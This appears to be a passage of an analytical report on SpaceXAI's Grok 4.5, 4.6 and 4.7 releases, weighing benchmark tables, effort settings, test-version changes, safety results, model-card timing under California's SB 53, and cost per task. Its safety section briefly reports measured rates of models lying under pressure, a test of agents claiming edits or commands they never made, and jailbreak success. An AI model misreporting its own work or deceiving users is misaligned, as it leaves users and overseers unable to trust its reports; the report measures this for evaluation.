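| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Jobs lasting hours on a computer's command line | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| EEBench | Designing circuits and other hardware that would physically work | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| AA Briefcase v1.1 | Office projects that would take a professional weeks | 1,657 | 1,546 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
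| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Multi-step legal work on a client's files | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Fable 5.1 has the best score on four of the seven tests: CursorBench, Terminal-Bench, AA Briefcase and HealthBench Professional. Its lead over Grok 4.7 is large on Terminal-Bench and slight on AA Briefcase. GPT-5.6 Sol comes first on DeepSWE and also beats Grok 4.7 on HealthBench Professional. Grok 4.7 leads on circuit design and legal work.

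AA Briefcase rates models on an Elo scale, like the one used in chess. On the standard version of that scale, a model rated *d* points higher should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of head-to-head comparisons. Grok 4.7, rated 111 points above Grok 4.6, would win about 65% of the comparisons between them. Fable 5.1, rated 21 points above Grok 4.7, would win about 53% of theirs.

The legal scores are low because a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every requirement. Suppose each task had 20 independent requirements. A model that met each one 91.2% of the time would pass 15.8% of tasks, and one that met each 92.2% of the time would pass 19.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 2.5% would correspond to meeting each requirement about 83% of the time. Small differences in reliability can therefore produce large differences in scores on this test.

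### Unequal reasoning effort

Grok 4.7 ran at xhigh effort on every test except DeepSWE, where it ran at high. Grok 4.6 ran at high throughout, and both rivals ran at max.

The difference is easiest to see on EEBench, because SpaceXAI's August model card, a document describing a model's tests and safeguards, gives Grok 4.6's score at both settings: 53.0% at high effort and 60.0% at xhigh. The September table shows only the 53.0%, beside 64.0% for Grok 4.7 at xhigh. With both models at xhigh, the improvement is 4 points instead of 11, so the setting accounts for nearly two thirds of the advertised gain.

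Extra effort helped Grok 4.6 much less on some other tests. Going from high to xhigh added 0.9 points on an earlier version of CursorBench, 1.1 on DeepSWE and 0.6 on CADBench, a test of computer-aided design. Most of Grok 4.7's gain on CursorBench would probably remain if both models were compared at the same effort setting. The August card has no xhigh score for Grok 4.6 on Terminal-Bench, AA Briefcase or the legal benchmark, so it is unknown how much the difference in effort affected those comparisons.

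DeepSWE is the only test in the table on which both Grok models ran at the same effort, and Grok 4.7 scored 5.8 points higher. Grok 4.6's score in the table is 65.2%, but in August SpaceXAI reported 65.9% for it on the same version of DeepSWE at the same effort. Chance variation between runs could explain the difference, so a gap of a point or less is weak evidence that one model is better.

### Changed test versions

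Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, 5.9 points higher than Grok 4.6, which scored 40.4%. SpaceXAI reported the Grok 4.7 score in its September launch post. In its August launch post, it had reported 69.9% for Grok 4.6, but on version 3.2 of the test, which has shorter tasks. Grok 4.6 scored 29.5 points lower on version 4.0 at the same effort, so the scores in the two launch posts are not directly comparable.

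The version change affected models' scores by different amounts, so adding 29.5 points to every new score wouldn't make the versions comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol lost only 25.5 points, falling from 67.2% to 41.7%. It was 2.7 points behind Grok 4.6 on the old version and 1.3 points ahead on the new one. Between Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 4.0, Grok 4.6's score fell from 26.0% to 20.3%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 34.6% to 37.3%.

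Rankings on the same test can change sharply from one card to the next. In July, SpaceXAI's card for Grok 4.5 put the model first on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long programming jobs, with 29.0% against 26.0% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 24.0% for Fable 5. The August card used version 1.1 of the test and ran each rival in its own maker's harness. Grok 4.5 scored 29.4%, but Opus 4.8 rose to 48.8% and Fable 5 to 45.0%. Grok 4.6 scored 31.9%. SpaceXAI left this test out of both launch tables.

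SpaceXAI reported each of its three summer releases on a different version of Terminal-Bench, so the headline scores of 83.3%, 26.0% and 38.0% can't be compared directly. Version 2.1 was worth replacing because it left little room to tell strong models apart. Grok 4.5 scored 83.3% on it, within about a point of the best rival, but 15.7% on version 3.0.

### Gains from each upgrade

The way around this is to compare each model only with its predecessor in the same set of results. These are the gains from the two upgrades:

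| Test | Grok 4.5 to 4.6, both at high effort | Grok 4.6 at high to 4.7 at xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | +11.9 points | +5.8 points (both at high) |
| CursorBench | +3.2 points | +5.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench | +10.3 points | +17.7 points |
| EEBench | +2.1 points | +11.0 points (+4.0 at equal effort) |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | +2.9 points | +3.8 points |
| AA Briefcase | +264 Elo | +111 Elo |
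| GDPval, professional documents and analyses | +227 Elo | +90 Elo |

The second upgrade was not clearly a bigger improvement than the first, even though it brought the larger base model and the first kept the old one. On DeepSWE, the only test here with the same version and effort throughout, the second upgrade added about half as many points as the first. Points may be harder to gain at higher scores, but the first upgrade also removed a larger share of the remaining failures, 26% compared with 17%. The two office-work tests also improved more in August than in September, even though Grok 4.7 was tested at higher effort.

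Grok 4.7's strongest result is on Terminal-Bench, where its score nearly doubled. This fits SpaceXAI's account of a reinforcement learning run weighted toward problems that take hours. Higher effort may also have helped.

SpaceXAI also tested whether Grok could help build its own successors, which might in time speed up releases. On the company's private test of model-development work, Grok 4.6 scored 61.1% and Grok 4.5 scored 57.1%. The test has only 29 tasks, so the gain amounts to about one task. In a separate trial, engineers asked an early copy of Grok 4.6 to speed up the software that serves its chat answers. It worked through 297 possible changes in five hours and submitted seven. SpaceXAI adopted three, which let its servers process 3.1% more input text and generate 1.5% more output in the same time. These gains are useful for five hours of work but far too small to explain a new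 model every month.

### Choice of rivals and tests

The main September table omits GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. Astra appears only in separate charts for three tests. It scored 1,542 on GDPval, below Grok 4.7's 1,695 and Fable 5.1's 1,735. Grok 4.7 has the highest EEBench score in the main table, but Deutscher noted that it scored below Astra on that test.

The August launch table had a larger omission. It compared Grok 4.6 with GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on ten tests but left out Anthropic's Opus 5. SpaceXAI's model card for the same release includes Opus 5, which beat every model in the launch table on six of the ten tests. On GDPval, for example, Opus 5 scored 1,849 and Grok 4.6 scored 1,753. Opus 5's 74.0% on DeepSWE would also have been the highest DeepSWE score in the September table.

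CursorBench raises a different problem, because its maker, Cursor, now belongs to SpaceX and ran the August tests itself. Grok 4.6 also trained on Cursor records of work that resembles the test's tasks, even if it saw none of the test questions. Nothing suggests that Cursor rigged the test, and Fable 5.1 beat Grok 4.7 by 5.5 points on version 4.0. Still, a good score on CursorBench is weaker evidence of general coding ability than a good score on DeepSWE, which the outside firm Datacurve created.

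Outside firms also ran many of the other capability tests in the August card, including Datacurve for DeepSWE, Atopile for EEBench and Vals AI for the legal benchmark. But SpaceXAI chose which tests, settings and rivals to put in the launch tables, and those choices mostly favored the new Grok model. The September post does not identify who ran each test.

### Safety results for Grok 4.6

SpaceXAI says it tested Grok 4.6 more widely before release than any earlier model, and the claim has some support. The revised Grok 4.6 card has 39 evaluation sections, 18 of them on safety or potentially dangerous abilities, compared with 31 and 15 in the Grok 4.5 card. SpaceXAI added at least one of the 39, a mechanical design test, after the launch. The number of tests does not indicate how long they took or how hard the testers tried.

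The results were mixed. Lower is better in every row of this table:

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard jailbreaks (tricks to get around refusals) | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Risky cyber requests allowed, HackerBench v0.2 | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| General harmful requests allowed | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Harmful requests allowed, StrongREJECT | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Failures on self-harm prompts | 0.50% | 0.84% |
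| Lying under pressure, MASK-Rectified | 0.67% | 1.90% |
| Made-up or unsupported claims | 0.98% | 1.7% |

The large improvement in the first row may reflect a change in the test, because SpaceXAI continuously updates that set of jailbreaks. The August card gives Grok 4.5 exactly the same score as in July, so the company may have compared an old score on one set with a new score on another. StrongREJECT, a published test, is probably the more reliable comparison, and the share of harmful requests that got through on it more than doubled.

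Some of these changes could be due to chance. The card doesn't give the number of self-harm prompts. With 1,000 prompts per model, the rates would mean about five and eight failures, a gap that could easily arise by chance. With 10,000, the counts would be 50 and 84, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

The rise in lying under pressure matters more in a model that works alone for hours, because users often rely on the model's own report of what it did. Grok 4.5's card included a more direct test, FalseClaimBench, which checks whether an agent claims to have made edits or run commands when it hasn't. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, ahead of the three rivals tested. SpaceXAI left the test out of the Grok 4.6 card.

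SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.6 stayed below the company's safety thresholds for biological and chemical knowledge. With safeguards off, the model scored 67.4% on a virology troubleshooting test, up from 65.5%. It refused all the dangerous requests in SpaceXAI's own biological and chemical weapons tests, where Grok 4.5 had failed to refuse 2% to 3%.

Outsiders checked only part of SpaceXAI's test results. SpaceXAI gave unnamed evaluators an unrestricted version of Grok 4.6 and wrote that they confirmed the company's findings on cyber capabilities. Their task was to measure the model's capabilities, not its safeguards. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests models, ran a set of radiological and nuclear prompts, on which Grok 4.6 scored 97.9%, the same as Grok 4.5.

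### Safety claims for Grok 4.7

For Grok 4.7, SpaceXAI announced "an entirely new safeguard stack" and called the model the strongest it had tested at refusing harmful requests and resisting jailbreaks. Because the safeguards were new, the August results may not apply to Grok 4.7, and the launch post gives only two numbers in their place.

Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky cyber requests on HackerBench v0.3. This doesn't show that the rate halved from Grok 4.6's 6.9%, because that August score came from version 0.2 and the September post gives no score for Grok 4.6 on the new version. The post also gives no rate for refusals of harmless requests, which SpaceXAI put at 0.0% for Grok 4.6 in August. In September SpaceXAI wrote only that Grok 4.7 rarely blocks legitimate security work.

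SpaceXAI wrote HackerBench, decides which requests count as risky and uses the results to adjust its safeguards. The test is therefore better suited to tracking the company's progress against its own rules than to comparing it with rivals, which may define risky requests differently. It is also unclear how the 3.3% rate would change with a persistent attacker. If each rewording of a request had an independent 3.3% chance of success, an attacker would have a nearly 50% chance of succeeding within 20 tries. Real attempts are not independent, so the true odds could be much higher or lower.

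Grok 4.7 also got the top score, 62.4%, on a biosafety benchmark from LatchBio, an outside company. SpaceXAI said the model led both in helping with harmless tasks and in refusing dangerous ones, but it didn't give separate scores. If the overall score were a simple average of the two, a model that helped with 95% of harmless tasks and refused 30% of dangerous ones would score about 62.4%. So would a model that helped with 30% and refused 95%, though it would be much safer to release to the public.

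SpaceXAI also began giving selected security partners access to Grok 4.7's offensive hacking abilities for defense research. This access may produce independent findings later, but the post includes none from before the launch.

### Model cards and California's disclosure law

A full model card would fill many of these gaps. xAI's *Trust & Safety*, a company web page that predates both releases, promises a detailed card for each frontier model. The dates on the cards for this year's models are:

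| Version | Release | Date on the model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | March 10 (API) | April 7 | 28 days |
| Grok 4.5 | July 8 | July 14 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | August 12 | August 12, revised August 17 | None |
| Grok 4.7 | September 21 | No card found | – |

Around the time of Grok 4.6's release, the news site Forkast complained that the model still had no card. SpaceXAI may have posted the card after the date it bears, or Forkast may have missed it, since the launch post doesn't mention it. The Grok 4.7 post doesn't mention a card either. That doesn't prove that none exists, but searches turn up none.

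As enacted in 2025, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including SpaceX, must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A model card can serve as the report. The law doesn't set a minimum period of testing.

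SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later training as well as the base. SpaceXAI hasn't disclosed its totals. Under the earlier illustration's assumptions of 10 trillion tokens and every parameter in use, the older base falls just below that limit and the newer one just above it. The company seems to treat its models as covered. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the safety policy it says complies with the act, supplies the thresholds in the Grok 4.6 card.

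If the law covers Grok 4.7, the report was due by September 21, since the model's new base makes it hard to argue that it isn't a new model. The launch post alone would not be enough, because it contains no summary of catastrophic risk assessments. The Grok 4.5 card, dated six days after that model's release, would also have been late unless SpaceXAI had published the same information elsewhere by July 8. It is less clear whether Grok 4.6 required a report, because it was a fine-tuned version of Grok 4.5 and the duty depends on whether the changes were substantial. Its card is dated the day of the launch anyway, as is the updated training summary SpaceXAI prepared for European regulators.

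A week before Grok 4.7 came out, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised. These included assessments of loss of control, the danger that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. SpaceXAI's recent model cards also contain little about this risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) made loss of control one of its two main categories of risk, but the cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6 have no section by that name, although their tests of honesty and sycophancy are relevant to it. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that California's handling of such cases could influence AI rules well beyond the state.

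### Whether the pace shortened testing

Nothing public shows that SpaceXAI cut its testing short to keep to a monthly schedule. The Grok 4.6 card came out sooner after launch than the Grok 4.5 card and covered more tests, even though Grok 4.6 launched only 35 days after its predecessor.

That card contains one possible sign of haste. Five days after the launch, SpaceXAI corrected its results on HackerBench, self-harm and MASK, along with a test it calls LAB. The list of changes doesn't give the original numbers, so the errors may have been trivial. SpaceXAI was right to correct them publicly, but at least three sets of safety results were wrong in the version dated launch day.

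The last days before Grok 4.7's release are harder to judge. SpaceXAI released the model ten days after Musk announced the late fault, and any extra training in that time could have made earlier safety results out of date. For example, a model that has learned to persist with difficult tasks might also persist with harmful ones. Ten days could be enough to repeat automated tests, which can run in parallel, but would be tight for outside experts looking for new weaknesses. The engineers may also have started the repair before Musk's announcement.

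Comparing testing logs for Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 would show whether testing time shrank. Each log would need to include when engineers finished changing the model, when each safety test began and ended, which version of the model it used, how long outside evaluators had, and which planned tests SpaceXAI dropped. So far, the company has published only one of these details for Grok 4.6, the version tested. Unless otherwise noted, the results in the model's card come from the final version that customers received.

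## Independent tests of scores and cost

SpaceXAI charged the same prices for Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, but the cost of completing a task rose with each release. In tests by Artificial Analysis, which publishes the Intelligence Index, an average task at high effort, the default setting, cost $1.04 with Grok 4.5, $1.86 with Grok 4.6 and about $2.73 with Grok 4.7.

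### How the Intelligence Index works

The index is a weighted average of scores on several tests, which the firm runs in the same way for every model. In version 5.0.1, Artificial Analysis used nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. AA-Briefcase, the set of long office projects, counts for 15% of the total, while a test of answering questions about long PDFs counts for 5%. The firm repeats several of the tests three or five times and averages the results, which reduces the effect of luck.

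AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which the firm converts to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Grok 4.6's rating of 1,546 in SpaceXAI's September table becomes 52.3%, and Grok 4.7's 1,657 becomes 57.9%. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the index, so the 111-point Elo gain adds only 0.8 points to it.

Artificial Analysis also replaces tests as models improve, which can change a score far more than a new model does. Grok 4.6 at high effort scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the index and 44 on version 4.3. It scored 31 on version 5.0.2 at xhigh effort. The scores fell because the tests had become harder. As with CursorBench, only scores from the same version are comparable.

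The firm calculates costs by multiplying the token counts reported by each model's provider by that provider's prices. It separates new input from cached input, which is text the provider has already processed for an earlier request and can reuse at a discount. The firm takes the share of input that gets the discount from its continuing measurements of each service, not from the test run alone. The published cost per task is a weighted average, so the long office and coding jobs strongly influence it.

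### Scores and costs for the three models

These are the main results. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Model and effort | Index version | Score | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, at launch | July 2026 | 54 | About 14,000 | $0.31 |
| Grok 4.6, low | 4.1.1 | – | – | $0.25 |
| Grok 4.6, high | 4.1.1 | 61 | – | $0.84 |
| Grok 4.5, high | 4.3 | 39 | – | $1.04 |
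| Grok 4.6, high | 4.3 | 44 | 36,000 | $1.86 |
| Grok 4.7, high | 4.3.2 | – | – | About $2.73 |
| Grok 4.7, xhigh | 4.3.2 | – | About 81,000 | $3.74 |
| Grok 4.6, xhigh | 5.0.2 | 31 | – | $4.68 |

The first row is from Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026). When Grok 4.6 came out five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 61 and reported a five-point gain. Grok 4.5's score must therefore have risen from 54 to 56 by then, presumably because the index had changed.

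Version 4.3 provides the clearest comparison of Grok 4.5 and 4.6. Artificial Analysis compared each model with the same rival in *Grok 4.5 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* and *Grok 4.6 (high) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. Grok 4.6 again scored five points higher than Grok 4.5, 44 to 39, and most of the gain came from agentic work. It gained 251 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, 10 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 9 on a test of automating tasks in business software. Both models scored 43% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and Grok 4.6 scored two points lower on the PDF test.

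An upgrade that kept the old base model and added more training on agentic tasks would likely produce that pattern. The pattern also supports SpaceXAI's own figures for the upgrade, which showed similar gains on AA-Briefcase and Terminal-Bench.

The costs for Grok 4.7 come from Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7: Same Price as Grok 4.6, Higher Cost per Task* (2026), which reports Artificial Analysis's measurements on version 4.3.2. It lists $3.74 for Grok 4.7 at xhigh and $1.86 for Grok 4.6 at high. Artificial Analysis's own comparison also gives $1.86 for Grok 4.6. Version 4.3 produced the same figure, so the small revision to 4.3.2 evidently didn't affect it.

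The cost per task about doubled, from $1.86 to $3.74, because both the model and its effort setting changed. At the same high effort setting, Grok 4.7 cost roughly $2.73 per task, about 47% more than Grok 4.6. The new model added about $0.87 per task, and raising its effort to xhigh added another $1.01.

Effort had an even larger effect on cost between the low and high settings. In Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 vs Claude Sonnet 5*, which uses version 4.1.1, Grok 4.6 cost $0.25 per task at low effort, less than a third of the $0.84 it cost at high effort.

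### Why the bill rose when the token price didn't

Output tokens account for only $0.27 of the $1.88 rise in cost per task from Grok 4.6 to Grok 4.7, although Digital Matters attributes the rise to them because Grok 4.7 wrote about twice as many. *Grok 4.7 Agents Score 46.3% Coding, 19.6% Legal Success* (Cross, 2026) puts Grok 4.7's output at 81,000 tokens per task, which cost $0.49 at $6 per million. Grok 4.6 wrote 36,000, which cost $0.22 at the same rate.

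Most of the money goes on input, because an agent has to reread its own history. Each time it edits a file or runs a command, the software sends the model the whole record of the job so far, along with the latest result. Suppose that a job takes 50 steps, that each step adds 2,000 tokens to the record, and that the model writes 700 of them. At Grok's prices, the job costs:

- 2.45 million tokens of old record, reread at the cached rate of $0.50 per million: $1.23
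- 100,000 tokens of new input at $2 per million: $0.20
- 35,000 tokens of output at $6 per million: $0.21

The total is about $1.64. If the same job took 100 steps, the new input and the output would double, but the reread text would quadruple to 9.9 million tokens, because rereading grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The total would then be $5.77.

On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.6 took about 53 turns per task, compared with about 103 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Grok 4.6 also needed a quarter as much input.

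SpaceXAI said it trained Grok 4.7 to work longer and check its results. A model trained this way tends to cost more per task, even if it writes no more at each step. It is also more likely to exceed 200,000 tokens in a prompt, at which point all of Grok's rates double. Rereading a cached record costs about $0.10 at 199,000 tokens and about $0.20 at 201,000.

Input also accounts for most of the cost of running the later version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* records 4.55 billion input tokens and 79.9 million output tokens for the model's full run at xhigh, or 57 input tokens for every output token. Even if every input token had been billed at the cached rate, input would have made up 83% of the bill.

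The cached rate is therefore very important, and SpaceXAI raised it with Grok 4.6. Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.5's cached rate at $0.50 per million tokens when the model came out in July, but at $0.30 by August. Grok 4.6 launched at $0.50, two thirds more than Grok 4.5 users had been paying just before, and Grok 4.7 kept that rate. The advertised prices stayed the same.

The higher rate for cached input may explain much of the jump from $1.04 to $1.86. If 90% of Grok 4.6's input came from the cache, the same work would have cost about $1.40 at the old cached rate. On that assumption, the higher rate accounts for $0.46 of the $0.82 increase, and extra tokens account for the rest. Pricing can't explain the further rise to $2.73, because Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7 have identical prices.

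### Musk's forecasts

Musk said that Grok 4.7 would surpass every other model, and that it would be more token-efficient than Grok 4.6 but slightly slower to serve.

The prediction about efficiency looks wrong. Grok 4.7 cost 47% more per task than Grok 4.6 at the same prices and effort setting, so it used more tokens, or at least more of the expensive kinds. Musk could still be right in a narrower sense if Grok 4.7 at medium effort solved as many tasks as Grok 4.6 at high effort for less money. Testing that would require scores and costs for both models at every effort setting.

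There is less evidence on speed. SpaceXAI said that it served Grok 4.7 at the same speed as Grok 4.6. On launch day, *Grok 4.7 pairs coding gains with the same affordable pricing* (Franzen, 2026) reported that no independent measurements were available yet and that the company had not given a tokens-per-second figure for its fast variant.

Speed per token matters less to a user than the time a task takes. *Grok 4.6 (high)とClaude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*, the Japanese edition of Artificial Analysis' Sonnet comparison, gives Grok 4.6 an output speed of 53 tokens per second and a time of 680 seconds per task (just over 11 minutes). Even if Grok 4.7 matches that speed, as SpaceXAI promised, writing 81,000 tokens at xhigh could take about 25 minutes, more than twice as long.

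Server speed also changes over time, which makes a small slowdown hard to detect. Artificial Analysis later measured Grok 4.6 at 76 tokens per second, 43% faster than before. One possible reason is that customers had moved to Grok 4.7, leaving Grok 4.6's servers less busy.

On August 13, Cognition, a company that makes AI coding tools, wrote that Grok 4.6 was a marked improvement on Grok 4.5 and had passed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving only Opus 5 and Fable 5 ahead. According to 凤凰网, Musk shared the post and added that Grok 4.7 would surpass all models once released.

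In August, Grok 4.6 scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, level with GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Fable 5 at 62 and Opus 5 at 63. A week later, it tied with Opus 5 for first place on the same firm's Agentic Index, at 59, according to a post that Musk shared and that appears in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). If Anthropic's and OpenAI's top scores had not changed, a gain of two or three points would have put Grok at or near the top of both indexes.

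Fable 5.1's wins in SpaceXAI's own launch table were enough to refute the forecast. One of those wins was on AA-Briefcase, a private test that Artificial Analysis designed and runs, so SpaceXAI probably got those scores from the firm.

After the launch, Musk ranked SpaceXAI third in agentic coding, while the news site Decrypt ranked it second. The rankings may differ because they include different rivals. On CursorBench 4.0, for example, the launch table shows Grok 4.7 behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts SpaceXAI second among the three companies. If OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra also beat Grok 4.7 on a coding test, SpaceXAI would be third.

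The choice of test also matters. Artificial Analysis' separate Coding Agent Index tests a model together with the coding tool that runs it. According to Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, the current version averages three tests, which cover changes to real software projects, command-line work, and technical questions about code. In July, before some of those tests were replaced, Grok 4.5 running in Grok Build was third, level with GPT-5.5 and just below Fable 5. The description "third in agentic coding" could therefore have applied to SpaceXAI two releases earlier.

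### "Twice as fast, at half the price"

SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.7 as "Twice as fast, at half the price of comparable models", without saying which models it meant. The price claim is true of the two rivals in the company's launch table, judging by token prices alone.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | $2 | $6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 | $20 |
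| Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $2 | $6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2 | $12 |
| GLM-5.3 | $1.40 | $4.40 |

Grok 4.7 costs half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol for input and less than a third as much for output. The price gap with Fable 5.1 is much wider. But Franzen's price list also includes Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which costs the same as Grok 4.7. The comparison with Qwen is reasonable because Artificial Analysis found in August that its rating on professional tasks was too close to Grok 4.6's to rank one above the other with confidence.

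Grok's price advantage had also shrunk since the summer, as SpaceXAI held its prices steady while some other models' prices fell. In August GPT-5.6 Sol cost $5 for input and $30 for output. OpenAI's cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna cost $1 and $6 when Axios compared it with Grok 4.5 in July, but only $0.20 and $1.20 in Franzen's September list.

Token prices can mislead for the same reason as before: agents mostly reread cached text. At high effort, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 wrote 44,000 output tokens per task on version 4.3 of the index, 8,000 more than Grok 4.6, and its output price was $10 per million instead of $6. Yet its cost per task was $1.79, slightly below Grok 4.6's $1.86. Its cached rate was $0.20, compared with Grok's $0.50. (Sonnet 5 was a much weaker model, scoring 32 to Grok 4.6's 44, so Grok was still the better value.)

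The software developer Simon Willison lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at $2 for input, $0.10 for cached input and $10 for output until November 30, with each rate doubling the next day. If it used the same number of tokens as Grok, the 50-step job described above would cost $0.80 at the November prices, about half of Grok's $1.64, and $1.59 at the December prices. Grok's headline prices are now half of Gemini 4 Carbon's for input and less than a third for output, but Grok would cost slightly more on this job.

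The slogan would have suited Grok 4.5 better. On the Coding Agent Index in July, that model cost about $2.50 per task in Grok Build, compared with $5.07 for GPT-5.5 and $11.80 for Fable 5. It cost less per token and used far fewer tokens, 1.9 million per task compared with 6.2 million for GPT-5.5 and 7.2 million for Fable 5. By September the price per token was still low, but SpaceXAI had given up some of the token savings to get better results.

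The "twice as fast" claim has less support. SpaceXAI included Sonnet 5 in one of its launch charts, and Artificial Analysis measured that model at 60 tokens per second when Grok 4.6 ran at 53. If Grok 4.7 was as fast as Grok 4.6, it was no faster than Sonnet 5. It may well have been twice as fast as some larger rivals, such as Fable 5.1.

SpaceXAI also sells a fast variant of Grok 4.7 with twice the output speed, but it costs $4 for input and $12 for output. Its input price is the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's, and its output price is 60% of Sol's. The speed and the discount in the slogan may therefore come from different versions of the product.

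### What users gained from Grok 4.7

Grok 4.7 became more reliable on factual questions, though not by knowing more. On Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience test, Cross reports an accuracy of 47% and a hallucination rate of 29%. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it didn't know. Grok 4.5 had an accuracy of 52% and a hallucination rate of 54% in July. For every 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

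| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 520 | 259 | 221 |
| Grok 4.7 | 470 | 154 | 376 |

Grok 4.7 gave 50 fewer right answers but 105 fewer wrong ones. Artificial Analysis noted in July that larger models usually know more and are more confident. Grok 4.7 has the largest base of the three models but showed less knowledge and less confidence, which suggests that later training made it more cautious.

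However, most of that improvement may have come with Grok 4.6. The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Grok 4.5 scored 25 and Grok 4.6 scored 30 in the same set of results, and Grok 4.7's figures imply a score of about 32.

For agentic work, the extra successes have to be worth the extra money. Grok 4.7 completes only 19.6% of tasks on the Harvey legal benchmark, so Cross argues that a team should expect to pay for about five runs per success. That would be right if every run had the same independent chance of succeeding, but a model often fails the same task each time. Someone also has to check which attempt, if any, is good enough to use.

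A more useful figure is the price of each additional success compared with Grok 4.6. On DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks on which SpaceXAI tested both models at high effort, Grok 4.7's success rate was 5.8 percentage points higher. If the extra cost was $0.87 per task, as on the index, 100 tasks would cost $87 more and produce about six more solutions, at about $15 each. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, with Grok 4.7 at xhigh, the gain was 17.7 points. At an extra $1.88 per task, each additional success would cost about $11.

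Either price is low compared with an hour of a programmer's time. But Grok 4.7 is poor value for routine jobs that Grok 4.6 already handles, since it would cost more for the same result. It made more sense to keep the cheaper model, or a lower effort setting, for easy work and use Grok 4.7 for long jobs that had been failing.

Many customers use coding tools through a monthly subscription instead of paying by the token. A model that uses more tokens costs them nothing extra until they reach their usage limit, which may happen sooner. They also notice waiting time more than price. In *Grok 4.6 is here*, a developer who had briefly used Grok 4.6 in Grok Build wrote that it felt a bit slower than Grok 4.5 but still fast enough. The developer hadn't yet decided whether its better reasoning made up for the delay.

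## Release dates of rival models

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21, after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. This was bad timing, because a new model gets more attention if it comes out before stronger competitors.

### Major releases from July to December

The calendar covers the main models that SpaceXAI and its rivals released between July 1 and December 6, 2026, where at least an approximate date is known.

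| Date | Developer | Model |
|---|---|---|
| July 8 | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.5 |
| July 9 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna |
| By July 22 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 |
| Shortly before July 24 | Google | Gemini 3.6 and two 3.5 Flash models |
| July 24 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 |
| August 12 | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.6 |
| September 1 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| September 3 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra (selected customers first) |
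| September 21 | SpaceXAI | Grok 4.7 |
| Same week (reported) | Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6 |
| About September 28 (estimate) | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| About October 27 (estimate) | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| November 9 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| November 17 | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
| By November 30 | Google | Gemini 4 |

The July dates for OpenAI and Anthropic come from two launch-day reports, *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here, with a trio of options* (Schenck, 2026) and *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (Forlini, 2026). *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (Anthropic, 2026) gives only the month of release, but *Claude Fable 5.1 is out, and the saving lives in the cache* (Vonk, 2026) was published the day Fable 5.1 came out. The November dates come from *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol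 AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

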